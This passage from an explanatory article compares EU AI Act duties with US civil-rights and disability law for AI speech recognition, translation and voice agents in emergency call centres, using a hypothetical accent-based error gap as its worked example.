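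If a speech recogniser feeds a program that suggests an urgency level, the Commission treats the two as one high-risk system, so suppliers can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts.

The draft is less clear about translation, because it has no example from emergency calls. Its nearest example, which also appears on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, is software that translates applications for public benefits. That software qualifies for an exemption for procedural or preparatory tasks because the translation isn't decisive. This reasoning fits emergency calls badly, because a call-taker who doesn't know the language may have nothing else to go on, whereas a caseworker has time to get a doubtful translation checked. A supplier could still argue that translation software, like transcription software, doesn't evaluate calls and so needs no exemption. The EU's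 Fundamental Rights Agency wants authorities to apply the exemption "clearly and narrowly" (FRA, 2025).

These guidelines are not binding. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### When the rules start

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities that suppliers need weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out by then.

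Systems already on the market before the new date don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The 2024 text of the Act required those intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. A centre that buys software in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before these duties apply.

Since 2 August 2026, suppliers of voice agents have had to make sure that people know when they are interacting with AI, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains. The rule doesn't cover software that listens silently to a call. But from December 2027, a centre will have to tell callers if a high-risk system helps it make decisions about them.

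### What the EU duties mean for an accent gap

Suppose a product transcribes emergency calls and suggests an urgency level to the call-taker. Its word error rate is 8% for most callers and 24% for one group.

Article 10 of the Act requires training and test data that are "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will serve. The supplier must look for biases that could affect health or safety, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. A supplier that tested only calm speakers of the standard dialect would have trouble showing that it met these requirements.

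Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure, so a WER of 24% isn't automatically unlawful. The supplier must state the system's accuracy in its instructions but could quote an average WER, which would be only 9.6% if one caller in ten belonged to the group with the higher rate. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring results for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". Omitting them seems hard to justify for an emergency line.

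Article 14, on human oversight, requires the supplier to design the system so that staff can understand its limits, override it and stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much. For this product, that could include a warning that transcripts are less reliable for some callers, and an easy way to replay the audio. The emergency centre must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

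A public emergency centre must also carry out a fundamental-rights assessment before it first uses the system. The assessment must set out the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they face and what the centre will do if those harms occur. The Commission's draft template is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Centres will have to use the final version and send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

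To compare speech recognition errors between groups of callers, a centre has to label callers by accent, which can reveal ethnic origin, or by speech impairment, which is health information. EU law gives both kinds of data special protection. The original AI Act let suppliers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, and the 2026 amendment extended this to the organisations that use the systems, "exceptionally and where strictly necessary". This makes testing on real calls legally easier, though centres must still follow strict safeguards.

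The main weakness is that suppliers of emergency-call software can generally certify their own compliance without an outside test. Most standards are unfinished, so suppliers also have no agreed method for measuring accuracy by accent. Two suppliers could test the same recogniser on different recordings and report very different accuracy gaps between accents.

### American callers with limited English

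Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" in programmes that receive federal money, including many 911 centres. For decades, federal agencies treated failure to serve people with limited English as possible national-origin discrimination. In its 2002 guidance, the Justice Department said that federally funded 911 lines must be accessible to people with limited English.

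In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language by executive order. He also revoked the 2000 order that the guidance was based on and told the attorney general to withdraw guidance issued under it. That July, the Justice Department encouraged agencies in a memo to consider AI and machine translation where they still provide language help. Title VI didn't change, because an executive order can't repeal a statute, but centres lost the most detailed federal explanation of what it required of them.

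A second change matters more for accent gaps because it weakened protection against unintentional discrimination. A recogniser that makes three times as many errors for one group has a discriminatory effect, though probably not an intended one. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about English-only driving tests in Alabama, the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could still act against discriminatory effects under their own regulations. In April 2025, another executive order made such cases a low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed the ban on discriminatory effects from its Title VI regulations. Other departments that fund emergency services have their own regulations, so a ban may still apply to some centres.

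Health care has a more specific rule. Under 2024 regulations from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), machine translation of text where accuracy is essential "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator". The rule applies to health programmes that receive HHS money. That should include an ambulance service paid by Medicare, and probably the medical call-taking it runs, but perhaps not a 911 centre run by a sheriff.

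The rule seems to cover speech translation that works through a transcript, because its definition of machine translation is text-based but allows audio input and output. It is hard to apply to a live call because nobody can review each sentence before the call-taker reads it. The same regulations require a qualified interpreter when a patient needs interpretation, so the safest course for a centre is to connect one and use the software only until the interpreter joins. New Orleans began with a similar arrangement.

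### Native speakers of a dialect

The evidence of recognition errors is strongest for people who grew up speaking African American English. Legally, only people whose primary language isn't English can count as having limited English, so these callers have no right to an interpreter and wouldn't benefit from the health-care rule on translation.

A Black caller could claim race discrimination under Title VI, but would have to prove intent. The Supreme Court has held in another context that intent means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A warning like the 2019 memo in Seattle could show that officials knew of a risk, but not that they wanted the harm.

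In 1979, a federal judge in Michigan treated dialect itself as a reason to act and ordered the Ann Arbor schools to help teachers take account of Black pupils' home dialect when teaching them to read. But the judge relied on an education statute that requires schools to overcome language barriers, and emergency services have no equivalent statute.

A white speaker from rural Appalachia would have an even weaker claim, since neither race nor national origin obviously applies. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on any ground and lists "language" and "social origin" among its examples, so regional speakers could at least argue that it covers them.

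### Callers with speech impairments

American law gives disabled callers the strongest protection. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), state and local governments must make communication with disabled people "as effective as communications with others". The regulations apply to 911 and cover people whose speech is affected by a stroke, cerebral palsy or a stammer.

People can sue to enforce this duty without proving hostility. For damages, most federal appeals courts accept proof of deliberate indifference, meaning that officials knew a violation was likely and failed to act. A test report showing a WER of 24% for people with speech impairments would therefore be useful evidence, especially if the centre had read it and done nothing, though it would help much less in a Title VI case.

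The ADA doesn't require equal word error rates. A centre could meet its duty by sending callers with speech disabilities straight to a person, provided they don't wait longer or get worse help. A voice agent that kept asking a caller with slurred speech to repeat the problem would be hard to defend.

### State laws on disclosure and reaching a person

Since January 2026, a Texas law has required state and local agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. This probably covers a voice agent on a county's non-emergency line. The law also bans using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but does not treat unequal effects alone as proof of intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce it.

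When a California state agency uses generative AI to communicate with people about government services, state law requires it to say so and to explain how to reach a human employee. In a phone call, the agency must give this notice at the start and the end. The California Highway Patrol, which answers many 911 calls from mobile phones, is a state agency, but the law doesn't apply to the county and city centres that run most of the state's voice agents.

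Neither law requires an accuracy test, either overall or by accent. The 2020 call-answering standard of the National Emergency Number Association, an American professional body, sets targets for speed, such as answering 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. A centre can meet that target even if its software transcribes callers' speech incorrectly.

### The same accent gap under both regimes

The duties for the imagined product depend partly on who has the 24% error rate:

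| Callers with a WER of 24% | European Union, from December 2027 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Second-language speakers | Supplier must examine and reduce bias; centre must assess the risk | Title VI applies, but private claims need proof of intent |
| Native speakers of a dialect | The same duties | No right to language help, and a race claim needs proof of intent |
| People with speech impairments | The same duties | Centre must communicate as effectively as with others, and callers can sue |

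In Europe, the market surveillance authority could demand the supplier's test data, order changes or take the product off the market. Fines for suppliers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A caller can complain to the authority and, if the system contributed to a decision with serious effects, ask the centre to explain the system's role. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, suppliers must also report serious incidents from the same date in December 2027.

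An authority would want to see word error rates by group on comparable calls, and the supplier's record of what it did about the gap. A supplier with a 16-point gap might well comply, even if the gap remained, if it had disclosed the gap, tried to reduce it and routed doubtful calls to a person, but it would clearly struggle to show compliance if it had hidden the gap.

In the United States, nobody has to produce those figures in advance. A caller's lawyer would have to obtain them through a lawsuit, or a federal agency would have to ask for them. An ADA case would need evidence that callers with speech impairments waited longer, got less help or had no effective alternative. A Title VI case would need evidence of intentional discrimination, which error rates can't show. In both regimes, the most persuasive evidence would be how often the product rated people in each group as low urgency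 when they needed an ambulance, since call-takers may catch many of the extra transcription errors.

If the supplier removed the urgency suggestion and sold only the transcript, most of the European duties would no longer apply under the Commission's draft. The American duties would hardly change, because Title VI and the ADA apply to the service a caller receives, whatever the software's intended purpose. A centre that served disabled callers worse because of the transcript could still violate the ADA.
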